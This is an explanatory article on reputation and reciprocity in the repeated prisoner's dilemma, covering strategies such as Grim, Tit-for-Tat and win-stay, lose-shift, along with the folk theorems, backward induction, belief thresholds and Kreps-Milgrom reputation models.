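# Reputation and reciprocity in repeated games played by boundedly rational players

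## The repeated prisoner's dilemma, reciprocity and reputation

In game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide, a repeated game is one that the same players play again and again, each able to see what the other did before. Two rival firms that set prices every month play a repeated game, as do neighbouring farmers who could help each other with the harvest every year. Repetition gives a selfish person a reason to behave well, because someone who cheats a partner today may get no help tomorrow. How much this affects behaviour depends on how well the players can work out what is good for them. Most of the classical theory puts no limit on that ability, but real players are limited.

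The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which a prosecutor questions two accomplices separately. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do better if both keep silent than if both confess. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* entry, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles of this form at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker supplied the name and story to make the idea accessible to an audience of psychologists.

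### One round

The payoffs below, the running example, come from Ariel Rubinstein's book *Modeling Bounded Rationality* (1998). Each cell lists Anna's payoff first and Ben's second.

| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Anna defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Ben cooperates, Anna gets 3 by cooperating and 4 by defecting. If he defects, she gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting gives her one more in either case, so she doesn't need to guess what Ben will do, or even know what he wants. Game theorists say that defection dominates cooperation. Ben's position is the same, so both defect and each gets 1, although each would have got 3 if both had cooperated.

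In the table, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 3, whatever the partner does. Evolutionary theorists call a game with this property a donation game. If the players took turns exploiting each other, each would get 4 in one round and 0 in the next, an average of 2, which is less than the 3 per round from mutual cooperation.

Experimenters use many different payoff tables, so comparing them requires a common scale. Dal Bó and Fréchette's (2016) survey of laboratory work, *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, rescales every table so that mutual cooperation gives each player 1 and mutual defection gives each player 0. In the running example, this means subtracting 1 from every payoff and then dividing by 2.

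| Outcome for the player | Original payoff | Subtract 1 | Divide by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Both defect | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Lone defector | 4 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Lone cooperator | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |

The game is now described by two numbers, g and ℓ. The lone defector gets 1.5, which is 0.5 more than under mutual cooperation. This difference is g, the gain from defecting on a cooperator. The lone cooperator gets 0.5 less than under mutual defection, and this difference is ℓ, the loss from cooperating with a defector. Here g and ℓ are equal because in a donation game, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by the same amount whatever the partner does. They can differ widely in other games, such as one laboratory game in the survey with g = 1 and ℓ = 8.

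In theory the rescaling is harmless, because adding a constant to all payoffs, or multiplying them all by a positive number, never changes which of two strategies gives the higher payoff. It seems harmless in practice too, since Dal Bó and Fréchette found that the constants they had subtracted and divided by were not statistically significant predictors of how often subjects cooperated.

### Many rounds

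A single round is called the stage game, and the whole sequence of rounds with the same partner is the repeated game, which experimenters also call a supergame. Sometimes the players know which round will be the last. In most of the theory they know only the continuation probability δ, the chance after each round that another one follows. With δ = 0.75 a game lasts 1/(1 − δ) = 4 rounds on average, but the players never know during a round that it is the last. δ can also represent impatience. If a player expects the game to go on forever but values next round's payoff at δ times its full value, and the one after at δ², the discounted total is the same as the expected total in a game with continuation probability δ.

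Whether to model a relationship as finite or open-ended is a matter of judgement. Rubinstein holds that the choice should depend on how the players think. The open-ended model still suits a relationship that will certainly end some day if the players don't take the end into account.

A strategy specifies a move for every possible history of play, so the number of strategies grows quickly with the number of rounds. In a two-round game, a player must choose an opening move and a reply to each of the four possible outcomes of the first round. That makes five decisions with two options each, or 32 strategies. A three-round game has 21 decisions and 2,097,152 strategies.

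Four simple strategies recur throughout this literature, and each requires a player to remember only the previous round. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) describes such a "memory-one" strategy with four numbers, the probabilities of cooperating after each possible outcome of the previous round. Here every probability is 0 or 1, so the table uses C for cooperate and D for defect. The column headings give the player's own last move first and the partner's second.

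| Strategy | First round | After C, C | After C, D | After D, C | After D, D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Defect | D | D | D | D | D |
| Grim | C | C | D | D | D |
| Tit-for-Tat | C | C | D | C | D |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | C | C | D | D | C |

A Grim player cooperates until somebody defects and then defects for ever. A Tit-for-Tat player cooperates first and afterwards copies the partner's last move. Win-stay, lose-shift is the least obvious of the four. Its user repeats the last move after a good payoff (3 or 4) and changes it after a bad one (0 or 1). Against Always Defect, play goes like this:

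| Round | Win-stay, lose-shift | Always Defect | Payoffs | Next step for win-stay, lose-shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | D | 0, 4 | Bad payoff, change to D |
| 2 | D | D | 1, 1 | Bad payoff, change to C |
| 3 | C | D | 0, 4 | Bad payoff, change to D |
| 4 | D | D | 1, 1 | Bad payoff, change to C |

After four rounds the defector has 10 points and the other player 2. A Tit-for-Tat or Grim player would have lost only the first round, and the score would have been 7 to 3.

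Win-stay, lose-shift is foolish against a determined defector, but it does better when two people who both use it mean to cooperate and one of them slips. Suppose Anna and Ben are cooperating and Anna defects once by mistake. If both play Grim, they never cooperate again. If both play Tit-for-Tat, Ben punishes Anna just as she returns to cooperating, then Anna punishes Ben for that, and so on, so each alternates between 4 and 0 and averages 2. If both play win-stay, lose-shift, Anna defects again because she has just earned 4, while Ben switches to defection because he earned 0. Both then earn 1, so both switch back, and two rounds after the slip they are cooperating again.

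To work out which strategies rational players would settle on, game theorists look for an equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Two players who always defect are in equilibrium, because either would get zero in any round in which they cooperated. Two Tit-for-Tat players are also in equilibrium if δ is high enough (at least 1/3 in the running example).

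Nash's condition applies only to the path that play actually takes, so a Nash equilibrium can depend on threats that nobody would want to carry out. Subgame-perfect equilibrium, which Reinhard Selten defended in 1975, is stricter because it requires the strategies to be best replies to each other after every possible history, including histories that neither player expects to see. Tit-for-Tat generally fails this test, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, and the feud shows why. When Anna slips, Tit-for-Tat requires Ben to punish her, which earns him 4, 0, 4, 0 and so on, worth 4/(1 − δ²). If he let it pass, he would earn 3 in every round, worth 3/(1 − δ), which is better whenever δ is above 1/3. So in almost every case where Tit-for-Tat is a Nash equilibrium, Ben would rather not carry out the punishment that the equilibrium depends on.

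### Reciprocity and reputation

David Hume described two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Each could use the other's help, but neither gives it because neither expects the favour back, and both lose their harvests. If the same two farmers live side by side for thirty years, they can practise direct reciprocity, answering past cooperation with cooperation and past defection with defection. Tit-for-Tat is the simplest form of this rule and Grim the harshest. Direct reciprocity requires only a memory of what this one partner did, so a Tit-for-Tat player needs no opinion of the partner's character.

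A person's reputation is what others have concluded, from past play, about the kind of player that person is. A third farmer who has never worked with either of Hume's two may still refuse to help the one known for shirking. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* distinguishes direct reciprocity, which relies on one person's memory of a partner, from reputation, which relies on the collective memory of a group, so that no two people need ever meet twice. Biologists call cooperation based on reputation indirect reciprocity. Unlike cooperation between a pair of neighbours, it also needs a social norm for revising opinions. In the models that *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* builds on, onlookers watch whether a player helps or refuses and update that player's reputation according to their norm. The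 norm has to cover some awkward cases, such as whether refusing to help a known shirker is good or bad conduct.

Reputation can also matter within a single pair. If Ben thinks there is a small chance that Anna is a committed Tit-for-Tat player, Anna may find it worthwhile to play like one for a while even though she is not. She then has a reputation for reciprocity, but she will stop reciprocating as soon as it no longer benefits her.

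### Limits on reasoning

Herbert Simon introduced the term "bounded rationality" in the 1950s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* entry, he wanted to replace the all-knowing agent of economics with one whose behaviour fits the information and computing capacity that living things actually have. In a repeated game, bounded rationality means limits on memory, computation, foresight or belief formation that stop a player from choosing the best possible strategy.

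Rubinstein argues in *Modeling Bounded Rationality in Economic Theory* (2021) that a good model specifies the procedure by which its agents reason, and that a model whose agents merely violate some requirement of rationality is a bad one. Partly for this reason, he left evolutionary models, whose agents react without deliberating, out of his 1998 book. Other researchers on repeated games define bounded rationality more loosely, and the limits they study fall roughly into four groups.

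Limits on memory and complexity are the most thoroughly worked out. Memory-one strategies express a limit on memory directly. Finite automata express a limit on complexity. A finite automaton is a strategy written as a fixed number of internal states with rules for moving between them, and the number of states measures its complexity. Always Defect takes one state. Grim takes two, one for friendly play and one for punishment, and it never leaves the punishment state. No finite automaton can cooperate and defect once, then cooperate and defect twice, then cooperate and defect three times, and so on, because the count never stops growing. Rubinstein illustrates the difficulty of counting with the example of having to turn right at the seventeenth intersection.

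Other players could find the best strategy but will settle for one that is nearly as good. An ε-equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player could gain more than some small amount ε by switching. Suppose the running example lasts exactly 100 rounds and both players use Grim. Each earns 300 points, and the most either could get by switching is 301, by defecting in the final round. Players who ignore a one-point gain will therefore keep using Grim. Rubinstein, who studies a closely related game, finds this idea unpersuasive, and the objection is a good one. Defecting in a one-round game also gains one point, so the same tolerance would justify cooperation there, even though that game is not long enough to be hard to think through.

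Players may also form poor beliefs. In equilibrium a player's expectations about the partner are correct, but the theory seldom explains how the player came to hold them. Rubinstein describes agents who judge an election from conversations with two acquaintances, and agents who can detect only short patterns. The second limit also applies to the prisoner's dilemma. If a partner repeatedly cooperates twice and then defects twice, cooperation follows either move half the time. A player who tracks only the partner's last move therefore cannot predict the next one, but a player who tracks the last two moves can predict it perfectly.

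Finally, some players learn by rules of thumb without reasoning about their partner, repeating actions that gave high payoffs or imitating players who earned more. In *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, each player compares payoffs with a randomly chosen role model and copies that player's strategy with a probability that is one half when the payoffs are equal and rises with the role model's payoff advantage. Such rules can favour different strategies from those selected by equilibrium reasoning. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) analyses simple learners who remember one round and seldom experiment. Always Defect, Grim and win-stay lose-shift can all be stable among these learners, but Tit-for-Tat never is, although it is a Nash equilibrium for patient players.

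### Two puzzles

When nobody knows which round is the last, theory allows too many outcomes to predict one. The folk theorems show that sufficiently patient rational players can sustain almost any feasible payoffs that give each player at least what they can guarantee alone, which is 1 per round in the running example. These outcomes include mutual cooperation, mutual defection, and an arrangement in which Ben always cooperates while Anna defects every other round, for an average of 3.5 to her and 1.5 to him. Dal Bó and Fréchette quote the economist Jean Tirole, who called this multiplicity "an embarrassment of riches". The theorems also do not explain how two strangers would arrive at one of these arrangements rather than another. Each stranger faces strategic uncertainty, meaning that they know the game perfectly but do not know what strategy the partner will use.

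When players know which round is last, theory predicts that they will never cooperate. Nobody can punish a defection in the final round, so rational players defect there. They then have no future cooperation to protect in the round before, so they defect there too, and so on back to the first round. Yet people do cooperate in games with a known end. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their behaviour in long games differs little from behaviour in open-ended ones until the final few rounds. Dal Bó and Fréchette read the experiments more cautiously and conclude that, on the whole, subjects with enough experience do treat the two cases differently. Rubinstein suspects that the problem lies in the argument itself. Induction is a standard method of proof in mathematics, but people do not routinely reason that way, and how they reason instead was still an open question in 1998.

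Researchers use several kinds of evidence to study these puzzles, with the fully rational player as the benchmark for all of them. Theorems establish what players with a stated ability could achieve. Computer simulations show how simple learners or evolving populations end up playing. In laboratory experiments, people play for money, and some experimenters also ask them what they expect their partner to do. Field records from markets and trading communities cover cases where partners change and new partners have to learn of a player's reputation. Learning algorithms and language models now play these games too.

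## Theorems on fully rational players: the folk theorems

In the running example, Anna can guarantee herself 1 per round, and Ben can hold her to that by always defecting. This is her minimax payoff, the lowest payoff to which the others can hold a player who always gives the best reply. The folk theorems relate minimax payoffs to feasible payoffs, which are the averages the two players can produce by mixing the four cells of the payoff table in any proportions.

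The oldest folk theorem was widely known among game theorists in the 1950s before anyone had published it, hence its name. By this theorem, any feasible payoffs that give every player strictly more than their minimax payoff are the average payoffs of some Nash equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game, if the players discount the future little enough. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) gives a proof of a few lines. Everyone follows a pattern of play that yields the target payoffs, and if one player departs from it, the others hold that player to the minimax payoff forever. The player gains in one round but loses in every later round, and the losses outweigh the gain when the discount factor δ is close enough to 1.

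To reach the target payoffs exactly, the players may need a random draw that everyone can see, so that they can mix the cells in the right proportions. Without one, they can take turns among the cells and come as close to the target as they like.

### Friedman's theorem and the threshold for Grim

The weak point of that proof is the punishment, since holding a player to the minimax payoff for ever may hurt the punishers too. Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, used a milder threat. After any deviation, the players switch to an equilibrium of the stage game and play it for ever. No player can gain by deviating alone from that equilibrium in any round, so the threat is credible and the strategies are subgame-perfect, although Friedman was concerned only with Nash equilibrium. His theorem is narrower, however, because it covers only payoffs that give every player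 more than the stage-game equilibrium does.

The narrowing makes no difference in the prisoner's dilemma. Mutual defection is the stage-game equilibrium and also gives each player the minimax payoff, so Friedman's threat is the harshest one available. When the threat is used to sustain mutual cooperation, the resulting strategy is Grim.

How patient do the players have to be? Suppose Ben plays Grim. If Anna cooperates throughout, she earns 3 in every round, worth 3/(1 − δ). If she defects now, she earns 4 once and 1 in every later round, worth 4 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both by (1 − δ) turns the comparison into 3 ≥ 4 − 3δ, so cooperating is at least as good when δ is at least 1/3. On the rescaled payoffs, cooperation is worth 1/(1 − δ) and defection 1 + g, since mutual defection pays 0 from then on. Cooperation therefore pays when

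δ ≥ g/(1 + g).

With g = 0.5, this threshold is again 1/3. No punishment is harsher than Grim's, so no other strategy can support permanent mutual cooperation below it.

Some patterns of play need more patience. Suppose Ben always cooperates while Anna defects every other round, so that she averages 3.5 and he averages 1.5, and both defect for ever if either breaks the pattern. Ben's temptation is strongest in the rounds when both are due to cooperate. Keeping to the pattern is then worth 3/(1 − δ²) to him and defecting is worth 4 + δ/(1 − δ), so he keeps to it only if δ is at least about 0.77. The players can sustain the same payoffs with less patience if Ben takes his whole loss at the start. Suppose he cooperates once while Anna defects, and both cooperate from then on, again with permanent defection as the threat. At δ = 1/3 Ben's total is 3δ/(1 − δ) = 1.5, the same as he would get by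 always defecting, so he is just willing to go along. Anna's discounted average is then about 3.67 and Ben's is 1. If the players can also use a public random draw to mix such arrangements, then at any δ from 1/3 upwards they can sustain every feasible payoff that gives each of them at least 1, and so everything the folk theorem allows in this game.

### Punishing the punishers

Fudenberg and Maskin wanted to find the full range of payoffs possible in subgame-perfect equilibrium with discounting. One of their examples, with the labels "help" and "harm" added here, shows why this is difficult.

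| | Ben helps | Ben harms |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna helps** | 1, 1 | 0, −2 |
| **Anna harms** | −2, 0 | −1, −1 |

Helping is better for each player whatever the other does, and both get their best payoffs in the table when both help. Friedman's theorem therefore adds no equilibrium payoffs. But Ben can hold Anna to 0 by harming her, so the minimax payoff is 0, and the folk theorem ought to cover every pair of equal payoffs between 0 and 1.

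Ben loses 2 per round while he holds Anna to 0, so he will do it only under threat of a worse punishment. Whoever inflicts that punishment must face a still worse threat, and so on. Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley, and independently Rubinstein, had solved this problem for players who do not discount, by making the punishments longer at each level. This fails with discounting, because very distant rounds count for too little to deter anyone.

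In Fudenberg and Maskin's solution for two players, after any departure both players use the minimax action against each other for a set number of rounds, then return to the original pattern. If either player departs during the punishment, it starts again.

For example, let δ = 0.75 and let the target payoff be 0.5 for each player. Before each round, a public random draw assigns both players to help, with probability 3/4, or to harm, with probability 1/4. Continuing this way has an expected discounted value of 0.5/(1 − 0.75) = 2 for each player. If either player deviates, both harm for one round and then return to the random draws. When both are due to harm, a player who obeys gets −1 now and 0.75 × 2 later, a total of 0.5. A player who helps instead gets 0 now, followed by a punishment round and the return to normal, for a total of 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375, so obeying is better. The same calculation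 applies in the punishment round, and neither player has a reason to deviate when both are due to help.

Two perfectly rational players can keep harming each other a quarter of the time, even in a game where the selfish action is also the friendly one, because each expects to be punished for being friendly at the wrong moment. The theorem is correct, but it is hard to believe that people would end up playing this way.

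With three or more players, simultaneous punishment may be impossible, and the theorem can fail. In Fudenberg and Maskin's counterexample, three players each choose between two options, and each gets 1 if all three choices match and 0 otherwise. Two of them can hold the third to 0 by choosing differently from each other. Yet no subgame-perfect equilibrium gives an average below 1/4, however patient the players are, because whatever the three are doing, at least one can get 1/4 by switching. Since all three always earn the same, nobody can reward a punisher without also rewarding the offender.

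Fudenberg and Maskin rule such cases out with a condition they call full dimensionality, meaning that the set of payoffs above the minimax point has as many dimensions as there are players. It is then possible to raise one player's payoff a little without raising the others' in step. The equilibrium has three phases:

1. Everyone follows the pattern that gives the target payoffs.
2. If a player departs, the others hold that player to the minimax payoff for long enough to wipe out the gain.
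3. Everyone then moves to a new permanent pattern, in which each punisher earns slightly more than he would have earned as the offender.

A punisher who fails to punish is treated as the next offender and permanently loses the bonus. Sufficiently patient players carry out the punishment because it lowers their payoffs for only a limited number of rounds, while the bonus lasts forever.

All these results assume that players see each other's moves. Fudenberg and Maskin cite work by Roy Radner, Roger Myerson and Maskin in which even the two-player result fails, because players see only the outcomes, which depend partly on chance.

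### A known last round

Now suppose that Anna and Ben will play exactly 100 rounds and both know it. The argument for defecting in every round works backwards from the last round and requires more knowledge at each step. To defect in round 100, Anna only has to be rational and know that the game is about to end. To defect in round 99, she must also be sure that Ben will defect in round 100 whatever she does now, so she must know that he is rational and knows the length of the game. For round 98, she must know that he knows the same about her. Round 1 requires 99 layers of knowledge about the other player. If the layers stop after three, the argument establishes defection only in the last four rounds.

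A fact is common knowledge when everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on without end. The backward argument requires common knowledge of the players' rationality and the number of rounds.

The proof is shorter if we assume a Nash equilibrium from the start. If an equilibrium included some cooperation, there would be a last round in which either player cooperates. A player who cooperates in that round could instead defect then and in every later round, gaining one point immediately and losing nothing afterwards, since both players were going to defect in the later rounds anyway. So no equilibrium includes cooperation. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* extends this result to correlated equilibria, in which players may also act on random signals. The shorter proof doesn't need the layers of reasoning because equilibrium already assumes correct expectations.

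Philosophers and game theorists have disputed whether rationality can remain common knowledge as the game goes on. Aumann (1995), in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality*, proved that if it does, players reach the backward-induction outcome in games of perfect information, where they move one at a time and see every earlier move. Players in the repeated prisoner's dilemma instead move simultaneously in each round, but the reasoning is similar. *Backwards induction in the centipede game* (1999) describes the objection that an unexpected move can undermine common knowledge of rationality. Suppose Ben cooperates in round 1. If the backward-induction argument is sound, a rational Ben would have defected, so Anna may now doubt that he is rational, or that he believes she is. Once she has doubts, the argument no longer applies to the remaining rounds.

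Ken Binmore has argued this since 1987 and considers it generally accepted that rational players need not follow backward induction after someone has left the predicted path. Aumann's theorem is about whether anyone leaves the path. The two questions are hard to separate, because whether Ben gains by leaving the path depends on how Anna would interpret it.

Less controversially, the argument fails if the length is not quite common knowledge. In *Finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma experiments without a commonly known end* (2012), one player receives the true number of rounds R as a signal, the other receives R − 5, and neither knows whose signal is correct. If Anna's signal is 20, either the game lasts 20 rounds and Ben's signal is 15, or it lasts 25 rounds and his signal is 25. In the second case, he thinks the game may last 30 rounds. Both know roughly when the game will end, but no round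 is commonly known to be the last. Mutual cooperation until the second-last round is then a subgame-perfect equilibrium outcome, and so is mutual defection.

*Cooperation in repeated games* shows that subgame-perfect equilibria can approximate every feasible payoff above the minimax point when players are only slightly uncertain about the game's length. The players always know the length to within a fixed margin. With probability 1 − ε they know it exactly, and their knowledge of each other's knowledge extends to a number of layers proportional to the length. Fudenberg and Maskin get the same range of outcomes in long finite games where the uncertainty is instead a small chance that a player is "crazy".

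The unravelling also depends on the stage game. Fudenberg and Maskin point to results by Jean-Pierre Benoît and Vijay Krishna on games with several stage-game equilibria. In these games, players can reward good behaviour by ending on an equilibrium they like and punish bad behaviour by ending on one they don't, so a known end need not destroy cooperation. Players can't do this in the prisoner's dilemma, because its stage game has only one equilibrium.

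### What the theorems leave open

The folk theorems do not favour any equilibrium over another, not even permanent cooperation over permanent defection. Applied economists often assume that firms settle on an equilibrium when no other equilibrium would be better for all of them. In their survey, Dal Bó and Fréchette cite a textbook example of this assumption and reject the assumption because laboratory subjects often fail to reach such an equilibrium.

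The theorems also don't explain how two strangers would come to cooperate, because every proof assumes that the players already share a pattern of play and know what will follow a departure from it. The players might have agreed on a pattern by talking beforehand, but then they could talk again after a defection and agree to skip the punishment, which would weaken the threat that sustained the agreement. For example, two Grim players stuck with a payoff of 1 each would both gain by agreeing to cooperate again. Many prisoner's dilemmas allow punishments that avoid this problem. The offender can cooperate while the victim defects, for instance, and the victim then has no wish to end the punishment early.

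The theorems also assume that players can do any amount of computation to find an equilibrium, although in repeated games with three or more players, finding one is in general as hard as solving an arbitrary one-shot game.

### How sure a cooperator has to be

Even a player who knows all the equilibria of the game still faces strategic uncertainty. Suppose Anna thinks that Ben plays Grim with probability p and Always Defect otherwise, and that she is choosing between the same two strategies. These are her expected totals on the rescaled payoffs:

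| Anna's strategy | Ben plays Grim | Ben plays Always Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Grim | 1/(1 − δ) | −ℓ |
| Always Defect | 1 + g | 0 |

Grim is at least as good for her when

p/(1 − δ) − (1 − p)ℓ ≥ p(1 + g).

Multiplying by (1 − δ) and collecting the terms in p gives the belief threshold, the lowest p at which Grim does as well as Always Defect:

p* = ℓ(1 − δ) / (δ + (1 − δ)(ℓ − g)).

In the running example g and ℓ are equal, so this reduces to 0.5(1 − δ)/δ, which is 1/2 at δ = 0.5, 1/6 at δ = 0.75 and 1/18 at δ = 0.9. At δ = 1/3, the lowest δ at which cooperation is an equilibrium, it is 1, so a player should try cooperating only if certain that the partner plays Grim. At δ = 0.4, Anna gains a third of a point in the original payoffs by playing Grim against a Grim player and loses one point by playing it against a defector, so she needs to be 75 per cent sure that her partner plays Grim.

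Cooperation can be an equilibrium and still be a risky choice, because the equilibrium condition takes the partner's strategy as given. The threshold g/(1 + g) therefore leaves out ℓ, the loss from cooperating with a defector. In *Prisoners' Other Dilemma*, Spagnolo and Blonski criticised models of collusion for commonly ignoring this payoff, and argued that cooperation is often implausible once it is counted. When g = 1 and δ = 0.75, cooperation can be an equilibrium whatever the value of ℓ, since δ exceeds the threshold of 1/2. But for cooperation to be worthwhile, a player must believe that the partner will play Grim with probability at least 1/3 if ℓ = 1, and at least 80 per cent if ℓ = 8.

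John Harsanyi and Selten's idea of risk dominance turns this into a yes-or-no test. In a symmetric game with two strategies, a strategy is risk dominant if it is the best reply to a partner who is equally likely to use either one. Applied to Grim and Always Defect, cooperation is risk dominant when p* is at most 1/2, which rearranges to

δ ≥ (g + ℓ)/(1 + g + ℓ).

This threshold is 1/2 in the running example, compared with 1/3 for equilibrium. Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo (2011), in *Equilibrium Selection in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, instead started from axioms that a rule for choosing among equilibria should satisfy, and also derived a critical δ strictly above the standard one.

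The gap between the two thresholds can be wide. In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011) varied the reward for mutual cooperation in a stage game where a lone defector gets 50, a lone cooperator gets 12 and two defectors get 25 each.

| Reward for mutual cooperation | Lowest δ for equilibrium | Lowest δ for risk dominance | p* at δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
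| 32 | 0.72 | 0.82 | Grim never pays |
| 40 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| 48 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 0.38 |

Although the analysis uses only two of infinitely many strategies, the choice of Grim can be defended because it is the least risky way to try cooperating. A defector can exploit Grim only once. The same is true of Tit-for-Tat, which has the same p*, but a defector can exploit win-stay, lose-shift every other round. In the running example at δ = 0.75, Grim does better than Always Defect if the probability that the partner also plays Grim is above one-sixth, while win-stay, lose-shift needs a like-minded partner with probability above two-thirds.

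The cut-off at 1/2 is less well justified. Rationality does not require a player to think the two strategies equally likely, and a player with good reason to expect Grim from 80 per cent of strangers should cooperate at any p* below 0.8. p* is better treated as a measure of how much trust cooperation requires, and in experiments it accounts for cooperation better than the equilibrium condition alone does. It also shows the effect of patience more clearly than the folk theorem does. Very patient players can still sustain almost any outcome in equilibrium, but p* falls towards zero as δ rises, so even a small chance of meeting a cooperator makes Grim the better of the two strategies.

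## Theorems on reputation: doubt about the other player's type

The belief threshold p* is based on an opinion of the partner that is fixed before the first round. In a long relationship, players revise their opinions of each other as they play, and a player who knows this can act to influence the partner's opinion. The models in this section include these changing opinions in the game. Each player has a type, which the others may not know. A rational type wants the highest total payoff, as in the folk theorems, while a commitment type follows one fixed strategy regardless of its payoff. A player's reputation is the probability that others assign to that player being a commitment type. They revise it after each move by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

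In the classic versions, the rational players reason without limit. Bounded rationality enters only because they suspect it in each other, and they may well be wrong.

### A small chance of Tit-for-Tat

Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, applied this idea to a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, where cooperation looks least likely. Anna and Ben play N rounds and add up their payoffs without discounting. Ben assigns a small probability q to Anna being able to play only Tit-for-Tat, and otherwise takes her to be rational. Both know he has this doubt. In the rescaled payoffs, a lone defector gets a (1.5 in the running example) and a lone cooperator gets b (−0.5).

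The solution concept is sequential equilibrium. At every point in the game, each player's plan must be the best one given that player's beliefs, and the beliefs must follow Bayes' rule wherever it applies. Sequential equilibria are hard to work out in full because play near the end is complicated, so Kreps and colleagues proved properties that all of them share.

If Anna makes a move that no Tit-for-Tat player would make, it becomes common knowledge that she is rational. The backward argument then applies to the rest of the game, and both players defect to the end and earn 0. A rational Anna therefore always answers a defection with a defection, since she would lose both points in that round and her reputation if she forgave it.

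We next find a minimum for Ben's payoff. Suppose n rounds remain and Ben cooperated in the previous one. He could cooperate until Anna first defects and then defect for ever. This earns him n against a Tit-for-Tat player and at worst −0.5 against a rational Anna, so in any equilibrium he expects at least qn − 0.5. If he defected in the previous round, he must first cooperate once, when Anna is certain to defect, to get a Tit-for-Tat player to cooperate again, and the minimum falls to q(n − 1) − 1.

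Anna's minimum follows from Ben's. She can imitate a Tit-for-Tat player, and Ben does at least as well against the imitation as against her equilibrium strategy. A Tit-for-Tat player never finishes more than 2 points behind her partner, because she answers every defection with one of her own, except possibly the last. So Anna can expect at least q(n − 1) − 3.

Now suppose that Ben has just cooperated and Anna is tempted to defect. Defecting earns her at most 1.5 now and 0 in every later round. Cooperating earns her at worst −0.5 now and at least q(n − 2) − 3 afterwards. Cooperating is better if

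q(n − 2) − 3.5 > 1.5, that is, if n > 2 + 5/q.

For any a and b the condition is n > (2a − 4b + 2q)/q. With a doubt of 10 per cent the threshold is 52, so a rational Anna behaves exactly like a Tit-for-Tat player as long as more than 52 rounds remain. With a doubt of 1 per cent the threshold is 502. While more rounds than the threshold remain, both types of Anna make the same moves, so Ben's doubt does not change.

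Ben might still defect early on, but he would lose points by doing so. If he defects once and then cooperates, he earns 1.5 and −0.5, a total of 1 over two rounds in which he could have earned 2. In the running example, each extra defection loses him another point. He can secure nearly N − 52 by cooperating, so he cannot defect often in equilibrium. The proof shows that he defects fewer than 57 times before the last 52 rounds, and Anna answers each defection with one of her own. At most 166 rounds therefore contain a defection, whether the game lasts 200 rounds or 20,000. In every equilibrium of a very long game, then, the players cooperate almost all the time.

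This bound does not restrict play in a game of 100 rounds. Kreps and colleagues get a stronger result by excluding equilibria that are worse for both players than another equilibrium. In the remaining equilibria, neither player defects while more than 53 rounds are left, so both cooperate for the first 47 rounds.

They themselves call these bounds loose. For a = 1.5 and b = −1, if Ben is practically certain that he faces a Tit-for-Tat player, their formula still allows defection in the last ten rounds, although he would defect only in the last one.

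Cooperation can survive even if Ben knows that Anna is rational, as long as she isn't sure that he knows. She will still imitate Tit-for-Tat in the hope of deceiving him, and he will act as if deceived because that also gives him a higher payoff. Kreps and colleagues also consider the case in which Anna knows that Ben knows but he isn't sure that she does, and cooperation survives there too. The backward argument applies again only when Anna's rationality is common knowledge.

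Tit-for-Tat may seem a strange strategy to suspect, because its move depends on the round before, and no payoffs for a single round could make a player want to follow it. Kreps and colleagues therefore sketch a second model, in which each player gives a small probability to the other enjoying mutual cooperation so much that defecting on a cooperator gives that person a payoff below 1. In one equilibrium, both players cooperate until the last few rounds, and either would take a defection as proof that the other has ordinary payoffs.

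Cooperation is possible in this model, but both players defecting in every round is also an equilibrium, because even someone who enjoys mutual cooperation wants to cooperate only if the partner does. Cooperation also requires each player to be unsure of the other's type. If everyone knows that Anna's payoffs are the ordinary ones, both players defect in every round, whatever she suspects about Ben.

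### Which odd type?

The result for Tit-for-Tat depends on Ben suspecting that particular strategy, and Fudenberg and Maskin showed how much the choice of suspected strategy matters. In one arrangement, Ben always cooperates while Anna defects in half the rounds, chosen by a public random draw. Ben averages 0.25 on the rescaled scale and Anna 1.25. Suppose each player thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the other is "crazy", meaning committed to this arrangement and to permanent defection once anybody breaks it.

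Is it worth a rational Ben's while to go along? If he breaks the arrangement with n rounds left, he gets at most 1.5 and then 0. If he goes along, he averages 0.25 per round against a crazy Anna, and against a rational one he loses at worst 0.5 once. He therefore goes along if

0.1 × 0.25n − 0.9 × 0.5 > 1.5, that is, if n > 78.

A 10 per cent doubt about the other player's type can sustain cooperation or, if the doubt is of a different kind, exploitation for all but the last 78 rounds. A similar crazy type can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each player more than the stage-game equilibrium, however small the type's probability, if the game is long enough. In the prisoner's dilemma, these are practically all the payoffs that the folk theorem allows.

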